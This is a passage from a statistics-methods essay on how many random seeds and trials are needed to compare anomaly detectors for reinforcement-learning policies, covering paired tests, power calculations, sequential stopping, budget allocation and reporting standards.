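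The bootstrap test redraws the trials of both detectors, as described earlier, and checks whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero. With five trials this range is too narrow, as is the bootstrap interval for a single detector. For Gaussian noise of 0.38, the bootstrap gives a margin of about 0.011, compared with 0.015 from Welch's test. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) warns against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 samples, and Colas and colleagues later raised the minimum to 50.

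They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten trials, but this warning seems to apply to their version of the test. With three trials per group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups, so an exact two-sided p-value is at least 2/20, or 0.10, and the test should never reject at the 5% level. In their simulations it rejected 12% of the time when the true difference was half an SD, so their code must have produced p-values smaller than the exact ones.

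Many programs for permutation tests draw random divisions of the trials between the two detectors instead of listing them all. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that published p-values calculated this way are often too small. Some packages return zero, which is impossible because the real division always counts as one of the possibilities. If a program draws w different divisions and b of them are at least as extreme as the real one, including ties, the correct p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this formula and sets out the conditions it needs. With five trials per detector, a computer can list all 252 divisions instantly, so random draws are unnecessary.

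An exact test checks whether the two sets of scores come from the same distribution, so a difference in spread alone can affect the result. With three trials per detector, the test cannot reach the 5% level, however large the gap between the scores.

### Scoring both detectors on the same policies

Some policies make every detector score well. If researchers score two detectors on the same policies and episodes, they can subtract one score from the other for each policy and analyse the differences. This paired comparison removes the effect that a policy has on both scores.

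| Policy | Detector A | Detector B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.800 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| SD | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.029 |

Treating the ten scores as unrelated gives a Welch interval of 0.044 ± 0.177, which is too wide to show which detector is better. The paired interval uses the SD of the five differences and is 0.044 ± 2.78 × 0.029/√5, or 0.044 ± 0.036, which excludes zero.

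The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the two detectors' scores across policies. With n policies,

variance of the mean difference = (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)/n,

where σA and σB are the SDs of the two detectors' scores. In the example, ρ is 0.98 and the last term cancels almost all of the other two. If ρ is zero, pairing gains nothing and costs some precision, because five differences have a t multiplier of 2.78, while ten separate scores have one of about 2.31.

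In the study by Szyc and colleagues, the free-energy detector led the largest-output detector by 0.0003. An unpaired test would not detect this difference, but pairing the scores by network shows that free energy did better on all ten networks. If the two detectors were equally good, the probability of all ten differences having the same sign would be 2 in 1,024.

A sign-flip test extends this reasoning to the size of the differences. It reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore cannot reach the 5% level in the example, even though detector A wins on all five policies. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. A paired t-test on the five pairs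 gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal.

Colas and colleagues treat runs as unpaired, which makes sense for learning algorithms because each run trains its own agent. PEDM and DEXTER can both score episodes from the same finished policy, so their results can be paired. The ensemble and DropConnect can't be paired this way because each needs its own kind of network, and giving both the same seed number would not change that. Agarwal and colleagues ran one Atari-playing algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because the graphics processors' calculations were not fully repeatable. A shared seed is therefore unlikely to link runs of two different programs.

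### A missing difference is not equality

At pole length 2, five trials showed no statistically significant difference between the ensemble and DropConnect (p = 0.95), but the two detectors could still differ in performance. In one of the Atari comparisons by Agarwal and colleagues, an improvement was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became so with more, so reporting "no improvement" after the first few runs would have been wrong.

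To claim that two detectors perform equally well, researchers must first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, in either direction. They can then use an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

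Under Gaussian noise of 0.38, the 90% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.022. The two detectors are therefore equivalent if the margin, meaning the largest difference that does not matter, is 0.03, but not if it is 0.02. On cartpole, the interval runs from −0.089 to 0.095, so equivalence would require a margin of almost 0.1. Few users would call a difference that large unimportant. Researchers have to choose the margin based on the application and before they see the scores, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough to show equivalence.

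A reliable difference can still be too small to matter. Free energy's lead of 0.0003 is probably real, but it is not a good reason to choose that detector. AUROC may also be the wrong measure. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compared six monitors for image classifiers on 27 OOD datasets and found that ranking them by OOD detection did not identify the one that was best at catching the classifier's mistakes. An agent may likewise cope with an unfamiliar condition or fail in a familiar one, and AUROC alone does not measure this, however many trials are run.

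### How often does luck pick the winner?

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) tested whether five trials are enough to identify the best detector in image classification. A common procedure there is to split a dataset's classes at random into known and unknown ones, train a network on the known classes, and test whether a detector can recognise images from the unknown ones. Researchers usually repeat this up to five times and average the scores.

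Kirchheim and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Softmax thresholding**, the baseline, flags images for which the network's confidence in its top class is low.
- **Temperature scaling** softens the network's confidence before applying the threshold.
- **ODIN** adds a small, deliberate change to each image, which affects the confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.
- **OpenMax** adds an "other" class, based on how far an image lies from the centres of the known classes.
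- **Monte Carlo dropout**, described earlier, here averages the confidence over several passes.

One study ran 1,000 simulations of each method on datasets of colour images, which took about 113 hours on two powerful graphics processors. Each simulation had its own random seed and its own division of the classes. To imitate the usual experiment, the study then drew five results per method from this pool, averaged them and recorded which method ranked first. It repeated this procedure 10,000 times.

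Five trials were not enough to identify one method as reliably best. The wins were split mainly among ODIN, OpenMax and temperature scaling, on every dataset and for every measure. ODIN usually won most often, but the other two also had a substantial chance of coming first. The exact shares appear only in a chart. The most extreme case was Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, scored by a measure that balances missed OOD images against false alarms. Each of the five methods, including the baseline, won more than 15% of those comparisons, so a team running the experiment once could have found any of them to be the best.

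The researchers also counted how many simulations it took before Welch's test showed a significant difference in AUROC between two methods. Only six pairings needed five or fewer, while several others showed no significant difference even after 1,000. These counts may be too low. If the researchers repeated the test after each new simulation and stopped at the first significant result, even two equally good methods would often have differed significantly at the 5% level by chance.

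The contests were probably less predictable than they needed to be, for two reasons. First, each simulation changed the classes as well as the seed, which is like changing both the policy and the list of anomalies in a reinforcement-learning study. In a separate test on handwritten digits, AUROC also varied considerably across the 100 seeds run on each of five fixed divisions of the classes. Second, the contests seem to have drawn each method's five results separately. All five methods work with the same kind of trained network, so comparing them on the same networks and classes might have produced a clearer winner.

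Kirchheim and colleagues stress that they wanted to test the procedure rather than rank the methods, and that other settings might change the results. Their win shares do not carry over to reinforcement learning, but the pole-length comparison suggests a similar problem. The difference between the two means is far smaller than its standard error, and if the detectors are equally good, each would come first in about half of repeats.

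### Many settings, many tests

The more settings a benchmark has, the more likely it is that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. If two equally good detectors were compared in 12 independent settings at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 12 settings shared by the ensemble and DropConnect, the threshold becomes 0.05/12, or 0.0042.

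Two of the 12 settings use pixelation, where the ensemble's scores never varied, so a test would be meaningless. In seven of the other ten, Welch's test gives a p-value below 0.05. DropConnect is ahead in three of these, all with weak or moderate noise, and the ensemble is ahead under the strongest impulse noise and in all three motion-blur settings. Four differences remain significant after the correction: the ensemble's lead in the three motion-blur settings and DropConnect's lead under the weakest impulse noise. The claim that the ensemble is better on Pong therefore has good support for motion blur, but the results for noise are mixed.

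With five trials per detector, the smallest p-value the exact permutation test can give is 0.0079. This is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons, so the test could not confirm any of the 12 differences, not even a gap of 0.2 with no overlap. A p-value of 0.0079 passes the correction only when there are at most six comparisons.

Choosing a detector's settings is a less visible form of multiple testing. Reporting the best of many configurations inflates the score, just as reporting the best of several trials does, so Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of configurations for each algorithm. Researchers also know their own method best and tend to tune it more carefully than the older ones they compare it with. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro say that finding a suitable dropout rate was one of their main difficulties. The ensemble has no dropout rate,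 so part of any gap between the two methods could reflect how well they tuned it, and more trials would measure that gap more precisely without removing the effect of tuning.

### Settings that share a policy

Counting wins, unlike the Bonferroni correction, requires the tests to be independent. The ensemble has the higher mean in 8 of the 11 Pong settings, but these wins may not be separate pieces of evidence. If the same trained networks faced all 11 kinds of corruption, a lucky set of starting weights could have raised the ensemble's score in many of them at once.

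Suppose a detector's scores have the same SD in each of K settings, and the correlation between any two settings is ρ because they share a policy. Averaging over the settings then reduces the variance only as much as averaging over K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent settings would. With 11 settings and a correlation of 0.5, that is equivalent to 11/6, or about 1.8, independent settings. Treating all 11 as independent would give a standard error about 2.4 times too small.

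The safest solution is to average over the settings first, so that each policy contributes one number, and then compare those numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) similarly averages over the modified versions of each Atari game before combining the games, but it does so to keep games with many versions from dominating the result.

### Combining settings into one figure

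Agarwal and colleagues developed a widely used set of tools for comparing learning algorithms across many tasks. They ran each algorithm 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of those runs to see how the published summaries would have varied. They recommend three tools that could also be used to compare detectors.

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the runs from all tasks, removes the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. DropConnect has 20 scores across four cartpole settings. Removing the five lowest and five highest leaves ten, which average 0.814, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.819.

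The stratified bootstrap gives an interval for such a summary. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, it resamples the runs separately within each task. In the Atari data, these intervals were reasonably accurate with 5 to 10 runs per game, while a bootstrap for a single game needed 20 to 30. With only three runs per game, the stratified intervals were too narrow.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. It uses the same pair-counting method as AUROC. The ensemble wins 13 of the 25 pairs of trials at pole length 2, 19 under Gaussian noise of 0.38 and all 25 under motion blur, so its probabilities of improvement are 0.52, 0.76 and 1. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. The measure ignores the size of an improvement,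 so winning every pair by 0.001 also gives a probability of 1.

These tools address a weakness in published comparisons. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, many papers in that area still report only means or medians, without confidence intervals. But not all of these tools suit detection scores.

The IQM was a response to Atari scores, where one game in which an agent does 50 times better than a human can dominate the mean. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so no single high score can have that effect, but the IQM still discards the lowest scores. If DropConnect's lowest score had been 0.300 instead of 0.612, the mean would fall from 0.819 to 0.803, but the IQM would still be 0.814. *Position* uses the ordinary mean because, it argues, a measure of reliability has to include the lower tail. As a supplement, Agarwal and colleagues offer the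 average of the lowest quarter of the runs, which is 0.699 for DropConnect on cartpole.

The accuracy of the bootstrap is also in dispute. *Position* tested eight algorithms in 14 environments and found that the intervals became reliable only with 10 to 100 seeds per combination, depending on how it weighted the environments. Its standard was stricter because all eight algorithms' intervals had to be correct at once. This requires very wide intervals, whose limits depend on the rarest bootstrap results, which are hard to estimate from a few scores.

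In the Atari experiments, every run on every game trained a new agent, so it was correct to resample each game separately. But if a detector is tested on every anomaly with the same policy, its scores across anomalies are linked. Resampling each anomaly separately ignores that link and makes the interval too narrow. It is better to resample whole policies and keep all of each policy's scores together, as Mittag and colleagues did.

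An interval computed over seeds doesn't account for the choice of settings. The ensemble leads DropConnect by 0.073 on average over the 11 Pong settings. It leads by 0.175 in the five settings with blur or pixelation but trails by 0.012 in the six with noise, so a benchmark with only noise would have put DropConnect slightly ahead. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports a similar problem on a much larger scale, where the algorithm that looked best depended on the metric, the data and the amount of tuning, even with robust summaries such as the IQM.

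Agarwal and colleagues show that a bootstrap can resample tasks as well as runs, to estimate how the result would change with other tasks of the same kind. Doing so made their intervals much wider. For Pong, this method would treat the 11 settings as a random sample of possible corruptions, although they are only four types of corruption at various strengths.

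## How many trials are needed?

The number of trials needed depends on what the researcher wants to find out. At pole length 2, about 15 trials would be enough to estimate DropConnect's mean AUROC to within 0.05. Eleven trials of each detector would usually be enough to detect a true difference of 0.10 between DropConnect and the ensemble. A researcher needs 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects one run in ten.

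Most studies run only a few trials. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep reinforcement-learning papers at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 18 that used MuJoCo, a popular set of simulated robots, 11 were based on three to five trials and only three on more than ten.

### Estimating one detector's mean

For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance h on each side of the mean, the number of trials is roughly

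n ≈ (1.96 × SD / h)².

With DropConnect's SD of 0.089 and h = 0.05, this gives 12.2. The table also allows for the larger t multiplier with few trials.

| Margin on each side | SD of 0.089 (pole length 2) | SD of 0.127 (force 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 trials | 9 trials |
| 0.05 | 15 trials | 28 trials |
| 0.02 | 79 trials | 158 trials |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many trials once the numbers are large.

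### Detecting a difference

To compare two detectors, a researcher first chooses δ, the smallest true difference worth finding. With n trials per detector and SDs of s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is SE = √[(s₁² + s₂²)/n]. A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The observed difference varies around δ, and 80% of the time it is above δ − 0.84 SE. The test therefore has 80% power when that point lies exactly on the significance threshold, so that δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. Solving for n gives

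n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / δ².

The first factor in the formula is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84, for 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which raises the number of trials by about a third. Using the t distribution instead of the normal distribution adds roughly one trial per detector.

At pole length 2, the SDs of 0.089 and 0.064 give s₁² + s₂² = 0.0120.

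| True difference in AUROC | Trials per detector | With the t correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 39 |
| 0.02 | 236 | 237 |
| 0.0034 (the observed difference) | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |

Such a small lead is not worth 8,000 trials.

With five trials per detector, the power to detect a true difference of 0.10 is about 40%. Power reaches 80% only when the true difference is about 0.16, or two SDs. When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the difference. With five trials at pole length 2, the observed difference typically has to exceed 0.11 to be significant, so if the true difference were 0.05, a significant result would usually overstate it by a factor of two or more.

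Colas and colleagues measured the power of Welch's test in 10,000 simulated comparisons for each combination of difference and sample size. The table shows their results for normally distributed scores with equal SDs.

| True difference | 5 runs each | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SDs | 9% | 19% | 34% | 69% | 94% |
| 1 SD | 27% | 55% | 86% | – | – |
| 2 SDs | 77% | 99% | – | – | – |

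They recommend about 100 runs for a difference of 0.5 SDs, 20 for one SD and 5 to 10 for two. The formula gives 63, 16 and 4 before the t correction. The first recommendation is 100 rather than 63 mostly because they tested 50 and 100 runs but nothing in between.

They also compared two real learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean reward was 0.93 SDs higher, and they estimated that 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm would detect this difference with 80% power. The formula gives about 19 runs of each, so ten is probably too few.

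Stricter significance thresholds raise all these numbers of trials. Testing at the 1% level, as Colas and colleagues suggest when the shape of the score distribution is uncertain, raises them by about 50%. A Bonferroni correction for 12 settings raises them by about 75%.

### Catching rare bad runs

If a detector fails on a fraction f of newly trained policies, the chance that n independent trials include no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The researcher has to define failure beforehand, for example as an AUROC below 0.7. The last column of the table gives the highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a study with no failures.

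| Trials | Chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1 run in 10 | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |

A detector that fails on almost half of all policies can still do well in five trials. If a failure affects one run in 20, it takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

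In the PuddleWorld example, where about 5% of deep Q-networks did very badly, Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough to show the high variation and 30 to estimate the mean accurately. At a failure rate of 5%, however, 20 runs contain no failure 36% of the time, and 30 runs 21% of the time, so neither number is a safe minimum.

They also recommend tolerance intervals, which are meant to contain a stated share of all runs with a stated confidence. The simplest kind extends from the lowest observed score to the highest and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It takes 46 trials to be 95% confident that this range covers at least 90% of runs. With five trials, the confidence is 8%.

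### Why the published advice differs

In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for students of computing and electrical engineering, Krishnamachari (2026) gives ten seeds as a practical minimum and calls 30 comfortable. An earlier paper by Colas and colleagues, *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommends at least 20 runs for a pilot study alone. Patterson and colleagues set no general minimum.

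These recommendations serve different purposes. Krishnamachari's numbers are rules of thumb for experiments in which a mean is the main result. If two detectors have equal SDs, ten trials of each give 80% power to detect a difference in means of 1.3 SDs, and 30 trials of each give the same power for a difference of 0.74 SDs. The pilot of 20 is for estimating the SDs, which takes more data than a rough estimate of the mean. Patterson and colleagues mainly address skewed scores, for which the number of trials needed depends on how rare the bad runs are.

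The advice on bootstrap intervals conflicts more directly. Patterson and colleagues and Krishnamachari both use them by default, while Colas and colleagues reject the bootstrap test below 50 runs because it produces too many false positives. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, they repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm, a version of DDPG, and compared them as if they came from different algorithms. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found a significant difference about 10% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%.

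Patterson and colleagues worry about the opposite case, where there are enough runs for the bootstrap but the scores are too skewed for a t interval. Krishnamachari prefers t intervals for fewer than about eight trials, provided the scores are roughly normal, which partly reconciles the two positions. For five detection scores, Welch's test is the better choice, although it cannot reveal failures that did not appear in those trials.

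### From a pilot study to a final number

A researcher can plan a comparison in five steps:

1. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** This should come from the application, such as the loss of AUROC that would make an operator prefer a cheaper detector.
2. **Run a pilot.** Each pilot trial must repeat the same stages as the final trials. If the claim is about a method, each one needs a newly trained policy.
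3. **Allow for error in the pilot SDs.** They may be far too low.
4. **Calculate n.** Include the t correction and any correction for multiple comparisons.
5. **Fix the stopping rule.** Write down the number of trials, or the points at which testing will take place, before the main experiment starts.

As an example, *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's parameters. Five pilot runs of each gave mean rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with SDs of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1, so the difference of 1,382 was not significant. The researchers calculated that the test would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time with five runs of each version, and 19% of the time with ten. They then used ten runs of each and found a significant difference.

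The calculation has two weaknesses. First, the miss rates of 51% and 19% match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, while the p-value of 0.1 matches a two-sided test. A two-sided test needs 13 runs for 80% power. Second, the target difference of 1,382 is the one seen in the pilot, and an estimate from five runs could easily be too high. Basing the target on what difference matters in practice avoids this.

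Errors in the pilot SDs can be more serious. In another example from the same paper, two algorithms each have a true SD of 1 and their means differ by 0.9. The correct number of runs is 17, but underestimating both SDs by 40% in the pilot would give seven. A study with seven runs would miss the difference more than half the time. With five pilot runs of each algorithm, the combined SD estimate is at least 40% too low about 6% of the time.

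One remedy is to replace the pilot variance with the upper limit of its one-sided 80% confidence interval, which falls below the true variance only one time in five. For two detectors with SDs in the same ratio as those at pole length 2, this multiplies the number of trials by about 1.8 after a pilot of five trials per detector, 1.4 after ten and 1.25 after twenty. With the 2021 scores as the pilot, the number of trials per detector would rise from 11 to 18 for a difference of 0.10, and from 39 to 69 for 0.05.

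Researchers can usually count the pilot trials towards the final total if they used only the pilot SDs to choose n. If they would have stopped and published had the pilot result been significant, the pilot was a first test, and the rule for repeated testing applies.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Suppose two detectors are equally good. A team runs five trials of each, finds no significant difference, then runs five more of each and tests all the data together. The first test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The second includes new data, so it can give a false positive even when the first did not, and the chance of at least one false positive rises to 8.3%. The table extends this calculation to more batches of equal size, assuming that each test uses the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors and that the SDs are known in advance. Tests that estimate the SDs, such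 as Welch's, behave similarly.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If a team keeps adding batches of seeds and retesting without limit, it will eventually get a false positive. Adding seeds only when the first result looks promising still raises the false-positive rate, which is about 7% if the team runs a second batch only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20.

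A simple solution is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide 0.05 by that number. With three tests, each would use a threshold of about 0.017. This keeps the overall false positive rate below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary because the tests share data.

Mathieu and colleagues' method, AdaStop, takes that overlap into account. The researcher chooses a batch size and a maximum number of batches. After each batch, the program adds up the differences so far and compares the total with the totals it gets by shuffling the labels within each batch, as in a permutation test. It leaves out shuffles that would already have ended the experiment, and sets the thresholds so that all the tests together give a false positive at most 5% of the time. The experiment ends when the unshuffled total passes the threshold or the maximum number of batches has been run.

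With batches of five trials and a limit of six batches, the first threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The smallest possible permutation p-value with five trials per detector is 0.0079, so the experiment can end after the first batch only if every score of one detector is higher than every score of the other. The motion-blur scores in the 2021 benchmark meet that condition.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had collected. With at most five batches of four runs per algorithm, AdaStop had 82% power and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for 80% power. Because 12 is an average, a team using AdaStop should plan for up to 20 runs per algorithm.

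The 5% guarantee holds when the two sets of scores have identical distributions, but it is only approximate when the distributions have equal means and different shapes. In one simulation, the two agents had equal means but a tenth of one agent's scores were far above the rest, and AdaStop reported a difference up to 20% of the time. A detector that occasionally fails badly would produce the opposite pattern, with a few scores far below the rest. Mathieu and colleagues advise setting the maximum at 30 or more runs per agent, which helps because the approximation improves with more data.

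### Dividing a budget between policies, fits and episodes

We can use the nested variance model introduced earlier to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing time. We keep the invented SDs of 0.08 between policies, 0.03 between detector fits and 0.12 between episodes. We also assume that training a policy takes an hour, fitting a detector five minutes and running a test episode six seconds. A team with 20 hours of computing time could choose any of these designs.

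| Policies | Fits per policy | Episodes per fit | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11,350 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 5 | 310 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 3 | 150 | 0.026 |
| 17 | 1 | 55 | 0.021 |
| 18 | 1 | 16 | 0.021 |

The best designs use one fit per policy and as many policies as possible. With one fit, the most efficient number of episodes per policy is

√(cost of a policy and its fit / cost of an episode) × σE / √(σP² + σD²),

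which is about 36 here. The exact number matters little, because 16 and 55 episodes give almost the same standard error.

A second fit for each policy is worthwhile only if fits vary a lot or training a policy takes very long. The most efficient number of fits per policy is (σD/σP) × √(time per policy / time per fit), or about 1.3 in this example. If training a policy took 20 hours instead of one, the most efficient number would be about six. Researchers who want to measure the variation between fits need at least two per policy, even when this makes the mean less precise.

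If the claim is about one finished policy and detector, the first two terms of the model disappear, and the whole budget should go to test episodes.

Two detectors don't need equal numbers of trials if one takes longer to train. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as long to train as one DropConnect network. Ten trials of each would mean training 60 networks. At pole length 2, fourteen DropConnect trials and six ensemble trials give about the same power to detect a difference of 0.10, and they require 44 networks, about a quarter fewer.

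### What pairing saves

When two detectors can score the same policies, the number of policies depends on the SD of the paired differences, s_d:

n ≈ 7.84 × s_d² / δ².

If both detectors have an SD of 0.08 and the target difference is 0.05, an unpaired comparison needs about 40 policies per detector. Each detector has its own set, so about 80 policies must be trained in total. If both detectors are scored on the same policies, about 20 are enough when the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5, and about eight when it is 0.8. The t correction adds about two policies to each of these paired figures.

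Krishnamachari gives the same formula with the first factor rounded to 8. According to the caption of his power chart, detecting a difference of 0.2 SDs takes nearly 80 seeds, but the formula gives 200. The caption's figures for larger differences agree with the formula, so 80 is probably a mistake.

Pairing works only if the shared parts of the experiment are the same. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with networks of different sizes that start from the same global seed. The larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights, so the two runs are at different points in the random sequence when they choose a starting position, and the agents start in different places. Seeding the agent and the environment separately prevents this.

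The simplest approach for detectors is to generate each policy's test episodes once, including the starting positions and fault times, and run every detector on the same recordings. Any random choices inside a detector should come from a separate random sequence.

### When only three or five trials are affordable

A few trials can still show a difference much larger than two SDs, if they repeat the right stage. They can also refute a claim that a detector never fails, since one bad trial is enough, though they cannot establish that claim.

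Five independent trials also give a confidence interval for the median, whatever the distribution of scores. Each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so the chance that all five fall on the same side is 2/32. The range from the lowest to the highest score therefore contains the median with 94% confidence. With three trials, the confidence falls to 75%. For the ensemble on the pendulum with a shortened rod, the five scores range from 0.583 to 0.619. If those trials were independent, 30 more would be unlikely to change the conclusion that the detector is usually weak there.

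Researchers can also make fewer comparisons. Patterson and colleagues suggest testing fewer algorithms and choosing ones closely related to the new method. A team that can train 20 policies could train four for each of five incompatible detectors, or ten for each of two. With equal SDs of 0.08, the first design has 80% power to detect a difference of roughly 0.19 between any two detectors, and correcting for the ten possible pairs would raise that threshold. The second has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.11.

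## What should a report contain so that readers can judge the result?

Conferences, benchmarks and guidebooks already have rules for reporting error bars and seeds. A paper can follow most of them without making clear whether a new seed meant a new policy, a new detector or only new episodes. A more useful standard would require the information that prevents each way people misread a mean and standard deviation.

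### What existing rules require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist, which in recent editions has included an item on error bars and statistical significance. Under its guidelines, authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how the bars were calculated, and whether they show an SD or a standard error. The item sets no minimum number of runs, and a paper can satisfy it with error bars over test episodes even when its claim is about newly trained policies.

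Mittag and colleagues wrote their rules specifically for OOD detection in reinforcement learning. Researchers must document the numbers of normal and altered episodes, the detector settings, the random seeds, the software versions, the "policy checkpoint" and "the confidence-interval method used for each reported metric". "Checkpoint" is singular, and the list omits the numbers of policies and detector fits, so a study of a single policy can meet all the requirements. The results go in a table with one row per detector and anomaly, and with columns for AUROC, FPR95, delay and several other measures, but none for spread.

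Krishnamachari sets a minimum of ten seeds and wants error bars to show 95% confidence intervals instead of standard deviations or standard errors. He also tells authors to define what counts as one independent observation. That instruction is in the ten-point list at the front of his guide but not in the checklist at the end, so a student who uses only the checklist could run ten seeds that change only the test episodes. His advice on reinforcement learning covers reward but not detection scores.

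### A minimum standard

| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| What each trial repeats and what it holds fixed | Taking variation between episodes for variation between policies |
| The numbers of policies, detector fits and episodes | Counting 200 episodes under ten policies as 200 trials |
| The score from every trial | Assuming that the scores cluster around the mean |
| The mean with a named interval, such as "95% t interval" | Taking the SD for the uncertainty of the mean |
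| The difference between detectors with its own interval, paired if both scored the same policies | Judging a difference by whether error bars overlap |
| How the researchers chose settings, checkpoints and thresholds | Taking the best of many attempts for a typical result |
| The number of failed or excluded runs, and the rule for excluding them | Believing that the method never fails |
| FPR95 or the false-alarm rate, beside AUROC | Taking a good ranking for a usable alarm |
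| Software versions, hardware and the source of any baseline code | Crediting the detector with an effect of the code |

A report should include at least these nine items because none requires another training run. Researchers already have the information or can calculate it from saved scores.

Ideally, a report also includes enough new policies to support a claim about the method, several detector fits per policy to separate the sources of variation, and a final comparison on seeds that nobody used during development. These additions mostly require computing time. Releasing the code, the saved policies and the score from every episode is also desirable and usually takes little effort.

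The minimum does not include a number of policies. A study of one policy is acceptable if its claims are about that policy.

### Stating what the seeds changed

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that identifies harmful text while a language model is still writing it. One trained component, the representation, sorts the language model's internal activity into 800 recurring patterns. A second network uses both the activity and the patterns to estimate the risk as the text grows.

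The researchers trained the second network with three seeds. Each seed also changed the split between training and validation data, but all three runs used the same representation. The SDs of AUROC across seeds were at most 0.004. The researchers write that their results show "detector variation with a fixed representation rather than variation across the full pipeline". Without that explanation, a reader might expect the same stability after retraining the full pipeline. The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be three detectors fitted to one policy.

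The researchers report that their detector, TRACE, beat an older one, Kelp, in five of six tests of detecting harmful text while it was being written. The tests used F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. In the sixth test, Kelp scored 0.735 and TRACE scored 0.734. TRACE's mean over three seeds in that test was 0.745, so it could have won all six with a different seed. The table of results by seed covers only TRACE, so it gives no interval for TRACE's lead over Kelp.

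### Wide intervals over three seeds

In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) compare three versions of an image classifier that examines several parts of a picture in turn. The first is a basic version, the second also blurs the edges of each part, and the full version both blurs the edges and can stop early. The table gives the differences in accuracy over three training seeds on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects.

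| Comparison | Mean difference (percentage points) | 95% paired interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring minus basic | 0.100 | −0.622 to 0.822 |
| Full minus blurring | −0.133 | −1.168 to 0.901 |
| Full minus basic | −0.033 | −1.786 to 1.719 |

Blurring lowered accuracy by 0.767 points in an earlier single run of each version, but its average effect over three seeds was slightly positive. The last mean difference, between the full and basic versions, was −0.033, and its interval shows that either version could be better by more than 1.7 points. A reader who saw only the mean might conclude that the two perform equally well. The researchers state that they describe the seed variation "without establishing equivalent performance".

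The paired interval here is ±1.75 points, wider than the unpaired Welch interval of about ±0.85 calculated from the published means and SDs. This is because the two versions' scores happened to move in opposite directions across the three seeds, and pairing also reduces precision somewhat when there are so few trials. Researchers should choose the method before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever interval suits their claim.

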